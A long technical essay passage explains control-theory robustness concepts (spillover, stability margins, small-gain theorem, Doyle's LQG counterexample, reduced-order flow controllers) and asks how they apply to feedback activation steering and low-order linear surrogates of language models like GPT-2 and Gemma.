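$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{t+1} \\ r_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.6c \\ -0.6b & 0.95 - 0.6bc \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_t \\ r_t \end{pmatrix}$$

If either $b$ or $c$ is zero, one of the off-diagonal entries vanishes and the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 0.5 and 0.95. Both are below 1, so the system is stable. Otherwise the eigenvalues solve

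$$\lambda^2 - (1.45 - 0.6bc)\lambda + (0.475 - 0.66bc) = 0$$

which depends only on the product $bc$.

| $b$ | $c$ | Largest eigenvalue magnitude | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | Stable |
| 0 | −1 | 0.95 | Stable |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.90 | Stable |
| 1 | −1 | 1.07 | Diverges |
| 1 | 1 | 1.03 | Diverges |

With $b = 1$, $c = -1$, and starting values $x = 1$ and $r = 0$, the controller's model predicts that $x$ will run 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. The true values are 1, 0.5, −0.11, −0.79. The first command pushes $r$ to −0.6, which adds 0.6 to the next reading. By the third reading $x$ is below zero, but the sensor still shows 1.12, so the controller keeps pushing $x$ down. The system swings back and forth, and the swings double in size about every eleven steps.

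With $c = 1$, the failure is harder to see in the sensor reading, because $x$ and $r$ move in opposite directions in the growing pattern and nearly cancel. The reading is only about 12% of $x$, so the controller's correction is too weak to stop the growth.

Halving the observation spillover from $c = -1$ to $c = -0.5$ restores stability. The slowest disturbance then dies out faster than it would with no spillover, so some spillover can help. The system is stable whenever $bc$ lies between about −0.80 and 0.42, and the distance from zero to the nearer limit is a simple robustness margin. These limits can't be determined from the controller's own model.

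### Worse performance without instability

The case with $c = 0$ is stable but can still cause harm. If $b = 1$ and $x$ starts at 1, the controller drives $r$ from zero to about −1 before $r$ fades, which would break a promise to keep the whole plant still.

Selivanov and Fridman (2023), in *Improved residual mode separation for finite-dimensional control of PDEs*, found the same kind of failure in a simulated one-metre aluminium beam with a two-centimetre actuator that bends it. They wanted to guarantee that no disturbance would produce a response more than $\gamma$ times its size, where the response combines the beam's movement and the control effort. A controller designed using the first five modes seemed to guarantee a $\gamma$ of about 6.97. The guarantee failed when they accounted for a sixth mode without changing the controller.

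The beam remained stable. The controller received the exact state of its five modes, so the sixth mode could not contaminate its measurements, and the beam's own damping made the ignored vibrations die out. However, a worst-case bound failed because its proof covered only part of the beam.

Their solution is to treat the controller's commands as a disturbance to every ignored mode. They calculate the most harm a command can do to each one and include the total in the penalty on control, so the design procedure favours gentler commands. With eight modes in the model, this gives a valid bound of about 20.2, compared with about 380 for the beam without control. Ignoring the other modes would have given a lower but false bound of 7.16. *Output-Feedback Control of the Semilinear Heat Equation via the $L^2$ Residue Separation* (2025) uses the same idea for heat flow, and still describes spillover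 as the critical limitation of controllers built on a few dominant modes.

### Remedies and the knowledge they require

The most obvious remedy is to filter the sensor signal so that the residual frequencies never reach the controller. This requires an engineer to know those frequencies, and they must be far enough from the ones the controller needs. A filter also shifts the timing of the signals it lets through, and Balas warns that this distortion can harm stability as much as the spillover it removes.

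*Reduced Order Modeling for Aero-Elastic Simulations* (Balas, 2006) first identifies the modes that are stable on their own but become unstable under control. A residual mode filter then simulates how these modes respond to the controller's commands and subtracts their predicted contribution from the sensor reading. Balas tested the filter on a simulated piston interacting with a fluid. The controller worked on the reduced model but made the full model unstable. Adding the filter made the full model stable again.

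In the two-variable example, such a filter would keep an estimate $\hat r$ and update it by $\hat r_{t+1} = 0.95\hat r_t + bu_t$. The controller would then use $u_t = -0.6(y_t - c\hat r_t)$. Any error in the estimate shrinks by 5% per step, and the eigenvalues return to 0.5 and 0.95. The filter needs the ignored part's decay rate, $b$ and $c$, but not all of them have to be exact. If the true $c$ is −1 and the engineer believes it is −0.5, the filter removes half the contamination, which is enough for stability. But if the engineer uses the wrong sign, $+1$, the filter doubles the contamination, and disturbances grow by 34% per step instead of the 7% they would grow without a filter.

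Adding damping requires less knowledge, because a material that absorbs vibration does so whether or not anyone has modelled the mode. In the example with $b = 1$ and $c = -1$, the system becomes stable if $r$ loses more than 32% per step on its own instead of 5%. Balas suggests coatings to damp high frequencies and separate dampers for low ones, which need damping most. The engineer still has to know roughly which frequencies cause trouble, and on a spacecraft the extra damping must not reduce stiffness too much.

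Better placement of sensors and actuators can prevent spillover. Every mode has points that stay still, as the midpoint of a guitar string does when its two halves swing in opposite directions. A sensor at such a point can't detect the mode, and an actuator there can't excite it. Finding these points requires knowing the shapes of the residual modes, and a point where one mode is still may be one where another moves a lot. Since most sensors and actuators act on a small area, Balas thought it very unlikely that placement alone could eliminate spillover.

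He also recommends weaker feedback, which excites the residual modes less, but this doesn't always work. In the example with $b = 1$ and $c = -1$, no constant multiple of the reading stabilises the system, because $x$ keeps growing unless the correction reaches a minimum size, and any correction that large destabilises the pair.

The last option is to include more modes in the controller's model. Grüne and Meurer calculate how many are enough for a class of systems that includes heat flow with chemical reactions, where successive modes die out faster and faster. Their method needs reliable equations for the whole system. Lin and colleagues distinguish residual modes that appear in some larger model of the structure from those that appear in no model. An engineer can compute a filter or a sensor position for the first kind, but has only broad measures, such as added damping, for the second.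 Balas observes that the residual part is usually the least known.

### Spillover in a language model

A probe on a language model can have a problem similar to observation spillover. Suppose an activation contains an amount $x$ of toxicity along one unit-length direction and an amount $r$ of formality along another. If the probe's weights point along the toxicity direction, its score is $x + cr$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. With $c = -0.3$, a formality of 5 lowers the toxicity score by 1.5 even though the toxicity hasn't changed. Skifstad and colleagues, who measure features this way, acknowledge that other features can affect the measurement because the directions are not perfectly perpendicular. They report that the approximation was good enough for the steering they tested, but this doesn't establish how large the error is for other features.

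A steering vector that moves features besides its target resembles control spillover. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found such side effects in 33–50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested. But the mechanism is partly different from a satellite's. The modes in Balas's analysis affect each other only through the controller, while a transformer's layers mix features directly, so a vector that changed only toxicity at one layer could still change formality a few layers later. Balas treats direct coupling between the modelled and ignored parts as model error, separate from spillover.

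A fixed steering vector is open loop. Within a forward pass (one run through the layers), the measured feature doesn't affect the vector, so a contaminated probe score can't either. The same is true in the example with $c = 0$, where the controller disturbs $r$ but the disturbance never returns to the controller. A fixed vector can therefore have serious side effects without causing spillover instability. Balas makes a similar point about a study of thrusters firing on a flexible beam in open loop. He found the study useful but warned against drawing detailed conclusions from it, because many of the interactions arise only under feedback.

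A fixed vector can still affect a language model's later activations, because it can change the text the model generates, which the model then takes as input. Generation could go wrong as a result, for example by becoming repetitive, but the cause would be the model's own feedback loop, not a controller reacting to a contaminated measurement. If a person or program adjusts the vector's strength based on a probe's scores, the vector is no longer fixed and the control loop is closed.

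Feedback steering, such as the method of Skifstad and colleagues, closes this loop automatically. A correction at one layer can move an unmeasured feature, which can contaminate the measurement at the next layer and change the correction there. The satellite has the same loop, but over time instead of across layers. A disturbance can't grow indefinitely within one forward pass, because the number of layers is finite. But one that grew by 7% per layer, as in the example with $b = 1$ and $c = -1$, would be more than seven times larger after 32 layers. The effects could build up over many more steps when the model generates a long text.

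Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2025) describe their method in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* as closed-loop. Skifstad and colleagues object that it uses control signals computed in advance, which makes it open-loop in effect. If they are right, the method can't suffer this kind of instability, but it also can't correct errors that appear while the model is running.

The loop is easier to see in robots. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) concerns models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Earlier methods set chosen neurons to a constant value, which often made the robot worse at its task because the value didn't adapt to the robot's surroundings. The newer method measures a quantity such as height, compares it with a target and adjusts the neurons at each time step. This loop runs through the robot's body and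 surroundings, and any part of them that responds to the steering and affects the measured height can cause spillover.

Most of the engineering remedies have counterparts for language models, but these require knowledge that is harder to get. A designer can make a probe insensitive to formality by removing the formality direction from its weights, but only if someone has thought of formality and found its direction. Moving a sensor or an actuator corresponds to choosing a different layer for the probe or the steering vector. A residual mode filter would have to predict, layer by layer, how the troublesome feature responds to steering. Damping is the hardest remedy to copy. A beam loses energy to friction whether or not an engineer has modelled the mode, but each transformer layer adds its output to a running vector, so a displaced feature stays displaced unless a later layer cancels it.

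## How much error in its model can a small controller survive?

An engineer who can't remove spillover can instead design a controller that tolerates it. The same tolerance has to cover every other difference between the plant and the controller's model, such as worn parts or an actuator stronger than its specification. Engineers can use control theory to calculate this tolerance, which is very small for some controllers that would be optimal if their models were exact.

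### Gain and phase margins

A feedback controller acts to reduce the error it measures, but the correction takes time to pass through the controller and the system being controlled. If the error oscillates and the correction arrives half a cycle late, the error has changed sign by then and the correction adds to it. If the correction is also as large as the original error, the oscillation sustains itself. Engineers express the delay as an angle, with 360 degrees to a cycle, so a half-cycle delay is 180 degrees.

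The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's amplification can change before a signal delayed by 180 degrees returns at exactly full strength. The phase margin is the extra delay, in degrees, that would bring the total delay to 180 degrees for a signal that already returns at full strength.

The course chapter *Stability margins* works through a loop described by

$$G(s) = \frac{1}{s(s+1)(s/10+1)}$$

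Setting $s = i\omega$ gives the loop's amplification and phase lag at frequency $\omega$. At about 3.2 radians per second the lag is 180 degrees and the signal returns at one eleventh of its strength, so the gain can rise 11-fold before the loop becomes unstable. At about 0.8 radians per second the signal returns at full strength, and the lag is about 45 degrees short of 180. An unexpected delay of roughly one second would add those 45 degrees and bring the loop to the edge of instability.

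Good margins in each control channel don't guarantee that the whole system is robust. NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a workshop lecture, analyses a simplified spinning satellite with two control channels. The satellite stays stable if only one channel's gain is wrong, by any positive factor, but becomes unstable if one channel is 10% too strong while the other is 10% too weak. A controller that adds a vector to a language model's activations has thousands of channels.

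### The small-gain theorem

To cover many kinds of error at once, engineers split the loop into two parts. The unknown model error is $\Delta$, and $M$ is everything known, meaning the plant model and the controller together. Each part's output is the other's input. The symbol $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ stands for the most that a system amplifies a signal at any frequency. If $M$ and $\Delta$ are each stable on their own, the small-gain theorem says that the loop is stable whenever

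$$\|\Delta\|_\infty \, \|M\|_\infty < 1$$

Suppose $M$ multiplies signals by at most 4 and $\Delta$ by at most 0.2. Each trip around the loop then multiplies a disturbance by at most 0.8. A disturbance of 1 returns as at most 0.8, then 0.64, and so on, and the total, including the original 1, is at most 5.

The NASA lecture also proves a converse. If $M$ amplifies some frequency more than fourfold, there is a stable error smaller than 0.25 that makes the loop unstable. The proof constructs that error, so engineers can try it in a more detailed simulation.

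The two-variable spillover example shows how conservative the theorem can be. There the controller's command moved an ignored variable $r$ with strength $b$, and $r$ contaminated the sensor reading with strength $c$. If a disturbance adds a constant 1 to the reading, the controlled variable settles at −1.2, the reading at −0.2 and the command at 0.12. That command holds $r$ at $2.4b$, which adds $2.4bc$ to the reading. This loop amplifies constant signals more than any others, so the theorem guarantees stability when $2.4|bc| < 1$, that is, when $bc$ lies between −0.42 and 0.42. The true limits are −0.80 and 0.42. The theorem's upper limit is exact, but its lower limit leaves out nearly half of the stable negative range because the theorem uses only the error's size, not its sign.

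This calculation relied on knowing that $r$ responds mainly to slow signals. An engineer who knew only the greatest amplification of $r$ would have to assume that amplification at every frequency, including the high frequencies where the controller reacts most strongly. The guaranteed range would then shrink to $|bc| < 0.06$.

Bounding the error separately at each frequency is therefore worthwhile. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese note in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that plant models are commonly accurate at low frequencies and less so at high ones. In one of the NASA lecture's examples, the model is accurate to within 10% for slow signals and much worse for fast ones. A controller that acts on signals up to about 6 radians per second tolerates 3.3 times the assumed error. A faster controller, which acts on signals up to about 30 radians per second, has a seemingly generous phase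 margin of 76 degrees, but an error only 70% of the assumed bound makes it oscillate.

### Optimal control with and without a full view

The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the standard optimal controller for linear plants, and Perrier's toy model of alignment relies on the same theory. It minimises the total cost

$$J = \int_0^\infty \left(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\right) dt$$

where $Q$ sets the penalty for deviations in the state $x$ and $R$ the penalty for control effort $u$. The solution is $u = -Kx$, where $K$ is a fixed matrix, so the controller needs to know every state variable.

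For a plant with one input, an LQR loop has a guaranteed phase margin of at least 60 degrees, and it stays stable if the gain changes by any constant factor greater than one half, with no upper limit. *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis* (Lehtomaki, 1981) derives these margins from a result of the control theorist Rudolf Kalman. The loop's response $L$ satisfies $|1 + L(i\omega)| \ge 1$ at every frequency. A signal that returns at full strength and 180 degrees late corresponds to $L = -1$. Where $L$ has magnitude 1, the inequality keeps it at least 60 degrees away from −1. Where $L$ is a negative real number, it must be −2 or below, so the gain has to fall to half or less before $L$ reaches −1.

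The guarantee has limits. Lehtomaki points out that no physical system has an infinite gain margin, because its phase is completely uncertain at high enough frequencies. If the plant has several inputs and $R$ penalises combinations of them instead of each one separately, the gain margin can be arbitrarily small. The guarantee also assumes that the controller acts continuously, and a controller that acts in steps can overshoot if its gain is too high.

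Most controllers can't measure the whole state, so they act on a running estimate of it. The standard optimal estimator is the Kalman filter, and an LQR controller that acts on its estimates is called a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. An LQG controller has the lowest possible average cost if the model and the noise assumptions are correct. But Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that it has no guaranteed margins.

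His counterexample has two state variables:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

Here $w$ is a random disturbance of intensity $\sigma$, and $v$ is sensor noise of intensity 1. The cost to minimise is $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$, averaged over time. If the controller could see both variables, the best command would be

$$u = -f(x_1 + x_2), \qquad f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$$

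With $q = 1$, $f$ is about 4.24. If the actuator delivers $m$ times the command, the plant stays stable for any $m$ above $2/f$, or about 0.47.

The sensor, however, reads only $x_1$. The estimator corrects its estimate of each variable by $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$ times the gap between the actual and predicted readings, and the controller acts on those estimates. The estimator assumes that $m = 1$. Stability now depends on a fourth-degree polynomial, and its last two coefficients must both be positive:

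$$d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)df > 0, \qquad 1 - (m-1)df > 0$$

With both weights, $q$ and $\sigma$, set to 1, the product $df$ is about 17.9. The second condition fails when $m$ exceeds $1 + 1/17.9$, or about 1.06, so an actuator 6% stronger than the estimator's model specifies makes the system unstable. A full stability test gives a lower limit of about 0.92. In terms of the small-gain theorem, the loop feeds back the effect of the actuator's error amplified 17.9 times.

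The margin shrinks toward zero as the weights grow. With both at 100, an excess of 0.7% is enough to destabilize the system. Smaller weights hardly help, because $df$ can't fall below 16, which keeps the tolerable excess below 6.25%. Doyle adds that plants that are stable without control can also have arbitrarily small margins.

How much this matters in practice depends on the noise assumptions. In Doyle's example the disturbance always pushes both variables together, so the estimator isn't prepared for an unexpected push on $x_2$ alone, which is what a wrong actuator gain produces. Suppose the designer assumes instead that the disturbance enters only through $x_2$. At an intensity of 1 the margins remain poor, with the gain confined to between 0.91 and 1.08 times its assumed value. But as the assumed intensity rises, the estimator relies less on its model and more on the sensor:

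| Controller, with $q = 1$ | Tolerable gain factor | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| LQR, sees both variables | Above 0.47 | 62° |
| LQG, Doyle's disturbance, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.92 to 1.06 | 9° |
| LQG, disturbance on $x_2$ only, $\sigma = 10^6$ | 0.52 to 6.05 | 51° |
| LQG, disturbance on $x_2$ only, $\sigma = 10^{12}$ | 0.47 to 167 | 61° |

The last row almost matches LQR. The designer doesn't have to believe the disturbance is that strong to design for it. Doyle himself suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the estimator, though the resulting estimator reacts strongly to real sensor noise. Lehtomaki describes general procedures of this kind, which recover the LQR margins if the plant is "minimum phase", which roughly rules out plants that first respond in the wrong direction.

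A model with very small errors may cause little trouble even without such a procedure. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that when a controller is designed as if an estimated model were exact, the extra cost grows only as the square of the error in the model's parameters, for both LQR and LQG. Halving the error therefore cuts the extra cost to about a quarter. The square law holds only for small enough errors. In Doyle's example, it must fail by the time the gain is 6% too high, because beyond that point the cost is infinite.

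Doyle concluded that LQG designers have to test the margins of every design. His plant isn't especially hard to control. A standard industrial controller, which responds to the error, its running total and its rate of change, tolerates any gain above a third of the assumed value and has a phase margin of 46 degrees. It isn't optimal under LQG's noise assumptions, but it tolerates far more error in the model than the LQG design does.

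### Testing a small controller on the full model

A controller designed on a reduced-order model has to tolerate the errors introduced by the reduction. Benner, Mitchell and Overton (2018), in *Low-Order Control Design using a Reduced-Order Model with a Stability Constraint*, tested this on 12 simulated heat-flow problems with 2,025 to 4,489 state variables. They designed controllers with ten state variables, using only reduced models with 256 to 484 state variables. In five problems, the controller failed to stabilise the full model.

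They then required each controller to stabilise the full model as well, and all 12 designs succeeded. This check was practical because testing a large system for stability takes much less computation than finding its greatest amplification. The check still needs the full model's equations, and a controller that passes could be close to instability, like Doyle's.

### Steadying a fluid with a few dozen variables

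Benner, Heiland and Werner (2021), in *Robust output-feedback stabilization for incompressible flows using low-dimensional H∞-controllers*, calculated how much reduction a controller could tolerate. They simulated two-dimensional flow past one cylinder and past a pair of cylinders. At the speed they chose, a steady flow is possible but unstable, so a tiny disturbance grows until the flow behind the cylinders oscillates. The controller has to keep the flow steady. With one cylinder, it acts through two small outlets in the cylinder's surface and measures average velocities in three regions downstream. With two, it rotates the cylinders and measures them in four regions.

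The design takes four steps:

1. Approximate the flow by linear equations that are accurate near the steady flow.
2. Find a bound $\gamma$ on the worst-case amplification, from disturbances to the measured flow and the control effort, that some controller can achieve. This is the H∞ approach, which limits the worst case where LQG minimises an average.
3. Shrink the linear model to $r$ state variables with a version of balanced truncation that also works for unstable plants. The values $\sigma_k$ that rank the variables are its counterpart of the Hankel values.
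4. Build the controller from the reduced model, so that it also has $r$ state variables.

The resulting controller is certain to stabilise the full linear model if

$$\epsilon(\beta + \gamma) < 1, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{1 - \gamma^{-2}}, \qquad \epsilon = \sum_{k>r} \frac{2\sigma_k}{\sqrt{1+(\beta\sigma_k)^2}}$$

In this small-gain condition, $\epsilon$ bounds the error from the reduction, and $\beta + \gamma$ bounds the gain from that error back to itself. An unstable plant can amplify signals without limit, so Benner, Heiland and Werner write each model as a ratio of two stable systems and measure the error in those systems.

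Benner, Heiland and Werner call $\gamma$ the "robustness margin", but a larger $\gamma$ means the controller tolerates less model error. With two cylinders, $\gamma = 12.54$ and $\beta = 0.997$, so $\epsilon$ can be as large as $1/13.54$, or about 0.074. With one cylinder, $\gamma = 313$, so $\epsilon$ can be at most 0.0032. The controller orders (the numbers of state variables) come from the plots in the 2022 journal version of their paper.

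| | One cylinder | Two cylinders |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity variables in the full model | 41,718 | 45,528 |
| State variables in the controllers tested | 30 to 48 | 12 to 29 |
| $\gamma$ | 313 | 12.54 |
| Largest permitted $\epsilon$ | 0.0032 | 0.074 |

Reduction also uses up tolerance that the controller may need for other errors. A full-size controller for the two cylinders could tolerate any further model error smaller than $1/\gamma$, or about 0.080. If the reduction takes $\epsilon$ to 0.037, half its limit, the guaranteed tolerance for other errors falls to about 0.037 under the paper's formula.

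In the simulations, controllers that met the calculated bounds kept the flow steady, but so did many that violated them. With one cylinder, the reduction bound was more than eight times stricter than the point where controllers began to fail. With two, the bound would have required keeping every variable with a $\sigma_k$ above 0.002, which was also much stricter than necessary. Another version of the condition uses the actual reduction error, which is available only after the engineer has built the reduced model. For two cylinders, this version perfectly separated the controllers that worked from those that failed.

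Benner, Heiland and Werner also designed two-cylinder controllers around the steady flow for a slightly wrong Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in a fluid. The theory covered an error of 2.4%, but controllers still worked at about four times that, and slightly larger controllers worked with errors of up to about 14%.

These are strong results for controllers with at most 48 state variables, given that the flow models have more than 40,000. But they depend on two simplifications. The programs that find the $\sigma_k$ calculate only some of them, and Benner, Heiland and Werner set the rest to zero when they add up $\epsilon$. This is common practice and probably reasonable if the values fall quickly, but it means the calculated $\epsilon$ is not a strict upper bound. The simulations also began at the steady flow, with a disturbance of about one part in a million, so they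 show that the controllers can stop an oscillation from developing, but not that they can calm one that is already large.

The second simplification reflects a general problem that Jones, Heins and colleagues describe in *Modelling for robust feedback control of fluid flows*. Many flows obey nonlinear equations, while most established design methods assume a linear model with finitely many variables. A guarantee based on the linear model holds for the real flow only while the flow stays close to the state around which the engineer made the approximation.

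### Could a language model have such a guarantee?

The flow controllers needed equations for the plant, a bound on the error in their reduced model, and a known state to stay near. For a language model, the equations are the easiest of these to get, because anyone with the weights can compute exactly what each layer does, whereas an engineer working with a real fluid has only an approximation. A program can also read every activation without sensor noise. A controller that uses all the activations at a layer, rather than only a probe's score, doesn't need an estimator, so it avoids the weakness that Doyle found.

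A bound on the error is much harder to get. Lehtomaki notes that mathematics can answer exactly how close a modelled system is to instability, but judging whether the errors it tolerates include the ones to expect in practice requires an understanding of the real system being controlled. He adds that engineers rarely state the range of inputs for which a model is valid, because nothing in systems theory requires them to. With a language model, a researcher can measure a reduced model's error on thousands of prompts, but the largest error in the sample may be far below the largest possible, especially if someone is looking for prompts that cause failures.

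A language model also has no obvious counterpart to the steady flow, because its activations change with every prompt and every new token. A margin calculated from a linear approximation around one prompt's activations would cover only prompts that produce very similar activations.

The missing information can be as simple as how strongly steering moves the feature. Suppose a feedback controller is designed to remove the whole gap between a feature and its setpoint at every layer, and the layers themselves don't change the gap. If steering is $m$ times as effective as the designer assumed, each correction multiplies the gap by $1 - m$. The gap shrinks as long as $m$ is between 0 and 2. At $m = 2.5$, each correction overshoots and the gap grows by half at every layer. If steering moves the feature the wrong way on some prompt, $m$ is negative and the gap also grows. This tolerance is wide,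 but to guarantee stability the designer would still have to show that $m$ stays between 0 and 2 on every prompt the model might receive.

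## Can a language model be described by a much smaller model?

For small changes around one prompt, a model with 32 variables can predict where in GPT-2-large an added vector will most affect a chosen score at the last layer. GPT-2-large, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1,280 activation values per token at each layer. The evidence is much more mixed on whether such a description also holds for larger changes, other prompts and newer models, which an engineer needs to know to control a current model.

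### Treating depth as time

As before, each layer serves as a time step. The state can be just the activation of the prompt's last token, from which the model computes the next token. The activations of the earlier tokens are held fixed. This loses no accuracy within one forward pass, because those activations don't depend on the last token.

The layers themselves are nonlinear. To linearise one, an engineer chooses an operating point, such as the activation that a given prompt produces without steering, and works out how strongly each output number responds to a tiny change in each input number. The matrix of these responses is the layer's Jacobian. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the layer computes

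$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + x_1x_2,\; x_2)$$

At the operating point $(1, 2)$ the Jacobian is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

According to the top row, adding 0.1 to both inputs raises the first output by 0.4, but the true rise is 0.41. Adding 1 to both should raise it by 4, but the true rise is 5. Making the change ten times larger therefore makes the error a hundred times larger. The Jacobian also depends on the operating point. At $(1, -2)$ its top-left entry is −1, so raising $x_1$ lowers the first output.

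To follow a small change through several layers, the engineer multiplies their Jacobians together. If steering adds an amount $u_k$ of a direction $v_k$ just before layer $k$, the deviation $\delta x$ from the unsteered activation follows

$$\delta x_{k+1} \approx A_k(\delta x_k + v_k u_k)$$

This has the same form as the linear systems that control engineers work with, except that the matrix differs from layer to layer and from prompt to prompt.

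### A surrogate with 32 variables

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, reduced these equations to a much smaller set, which they call a surrogate. They used ten two-class tasks, including toxicity, irony, hate speech and the sentiment of film reviews. For each task they split the labelled prompts into three separate groups, one for finding the concept direction, one for building the surrogate and one for testing it.

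The construction has four steps:

1. At each layer, take the difference between the two classes' average activations, as for a steering vector, and scale it to length 1. This gives the concept direction $v_k$.
2. Work out how the layers transform a push along $v_k$, averaged over 128 prompts, and collect 31 further directions from the results. Mathematicians call this a Krylov construction. It favours the directions that steering actually excites, and it predicted better than 31 random directions.
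3. For each prompt, rewrite every layer's Jacobian in terms of the 32 directions. In GPT-2-large, this replaces a matrix of about 1.6 million entries with one of 1,024.
4. Multiply the small matrices from layer $k$ to the end to predict the layer's gain, which is the change in the final concept score per unit of $v_k$ added there.

The final concept score is the component of the last layer's activation along that layer's concept direction. To measure the true gain, Nettasinghe and Joseph added $0.1v_k$ in the full model, separately subtracted it, and divided the difference between the two average scores by 0.2. They did this on the test prompts for every layer and compared the resulting curve with the predicted one. Spearman correlation measures how closely the order of the layers matches between the two curves, and Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between the curves'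 values is to a straight line.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Mean Spearman | Mean Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 12 | about 0.77 | about 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 355 million | 24 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 774 million | 36 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Nettasinghe and Joseph conclude that larger models are easier to describe with a small linear surrogate. They base this on three models from one old family, which is weak evidence for a scaling law, especially as most of the improvement comes from the largest. The trend is also less consistent for individual tasks than for the average.

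The near-perfect correlations do not rule out two kinds of error. A predicted curve that was half the true height at every layer would still have a correlation of 1. Both curves are also averages over many prompts, so errors on individual prompts can cancel out. A controller acts on one prompt at a time and needs an accurate estimate of the size of its effect on that prompt.

The number of layers helps explain why there are so few variables. GPT-2-large has 36 layers, and steering adds a push along one direction at each. For a single prompt, the linear response at any depth is therefore a mixture of at most 36 directions, however wide the model is. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so 32 well-chosen directions could represent its whole response. Its lower correlation must have another cause, such as Jacobians that vary more between prompts. This would fit Nettasinghe and Joseph's suggestion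 that greater width makes the Jacobians steadier, which they say they haven't proved.

The paper describes the surrogate as deliberately local. It covers small changes, one prompt's context at a time, and a single score, and the paper doesn't test how steering changes the generated text. Unlike balanced truncation, the method has no bound on the error from the directions it leaves out. Building the surrogate also requires running the full model on each prompt, so it can help design interventions but can't replace the model.

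### Spreading an intervention across layers

The predicted gains can be used to divide a steering intervention among the layers. If the gains are $h_1, h_2, \dots$ and the effects add up, injecting $u_k$ at each layer shifts the final score by $h_1u_1 + h_2u_2 + \dots$. Nettasinghe and Joseph define the energy of the intervention as the sum of the squares of the $u_k$. The inputs that achieve a target shift $\Delta$ with the least energy are proportional to the gains:

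$$u_k = \frac{\Delta\, h_k}{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \cdots}$$

Suppose three layers have gains of 1, 2 and 2, and the target shift is 0.9. The squares of the gains add up to 9, so each input is its layer's gain multiplied by 0.9/9, or 0.1.

| Schedule | Inputs | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to gain | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Equal at every layer | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.097 |
| Last layer only | 0, 0, 0.45 | 0.2025 |
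| First layer only | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.81 |

Equal inputs need only 8% more energy than the best ones here because the gains are similar. In GPT-2-large, equal inputs often needed two to five times the energy of the proportional schedule, and steering at the last layer alone often needed about ten times as much. The gains in that model must therefore be very uneven. For instance, equal inputs would need four times the energy if a quarter of the layers had equal gains and the rest had none.

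These comparisons used the full model, so they show that the surrogate's proportions are useful. But the surrogate supplied only the proportions, and Nettasinghe and Joseph found the overall strength by trying different values in the full model until the score reached its target. The proportions can also be wrong for a particular prompt. If its true gains were 1, 2 and −2, the inputs in the first row would raise the score by 0.1 instead of 0.9.

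Energy is also an imperfect measure of how gentle an intervention is. A push of 0.1 has the same energy at every layer, although the typical size of an activation varies between layers. Energy doesn't account for side effects on other features either.

### Does one set of Jacobians fit many prompts?

Computing new Jacobians for every prompt is slow and takes a lot of memory. Skifstad and colleagues avoid this in their feedback controller by computing one Jacobian per layer in advance and reusing it. This works only if a layer's Jacobian stays similar from prompt to prompt. To test this, they computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and compared them in pairs.

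A Jacobian turns a ball of small input changes into an ellipsoid of output changes. The longest axes of the ellipsoid are the directions in which the layer's output responds most strongly. For two Jacobians $W$ and $X$, the similarity score compares the $m$ longest axes of each:

$$\text{sim}_m(W, X) = \frac{\|(U_W\Sigma_W)^\top (U_X\Sigma_X)\|_*}{\|\Sigma_W\|_F\,\|\Sigma_X\|_F}$$

The columns of $U$ are the directions of the axes, and $\Sigma$ holds their lengths. The norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the axis lengths of its own ellipsoid), and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 0 if every axis of one ellipsoid is perpendicular to every axis of the other, and 1 if the axes coincide and their lengths are in the same proportions. When $m = 1$, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two longest axes, so 0.8 corresponds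 to 37 degrees and 0.5 to 60 degrees.

For unrelated prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and were lower in the middle layers. Even when all the prompts were about the same concept, "cloud", the scores in the middle layers were only around 0.5. A single Jacobian is therefore a reasonable approximation in the early and late layers but a rough one in the middle.

Two Jacobians can score 1 without being interchangeable, because the score doesn't depend on which input changes produce the output changes. They could score 1 if a change in toxicity under one produced the same output change as a change in formality under the other. The score also doesn't depend on sign, so $A$ and $-A$ score 1 even though a push that raises a feature under one lowers it under the other.

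Skifstad and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama-3-8B and two smaller models, and also compared Jacobians on prompts about code and law in models as large as Qwen2.5-32B. When they mixed code prompts with Japanese text or with adversarial prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, the Jacobians matched better within each group than between groups. These tests extend the evidence to models about 40 times the size of GPT-2-large. But they compare Jacobians with each other, and don't show whether a surrogate with a few dozen variables can predict gains in such models.

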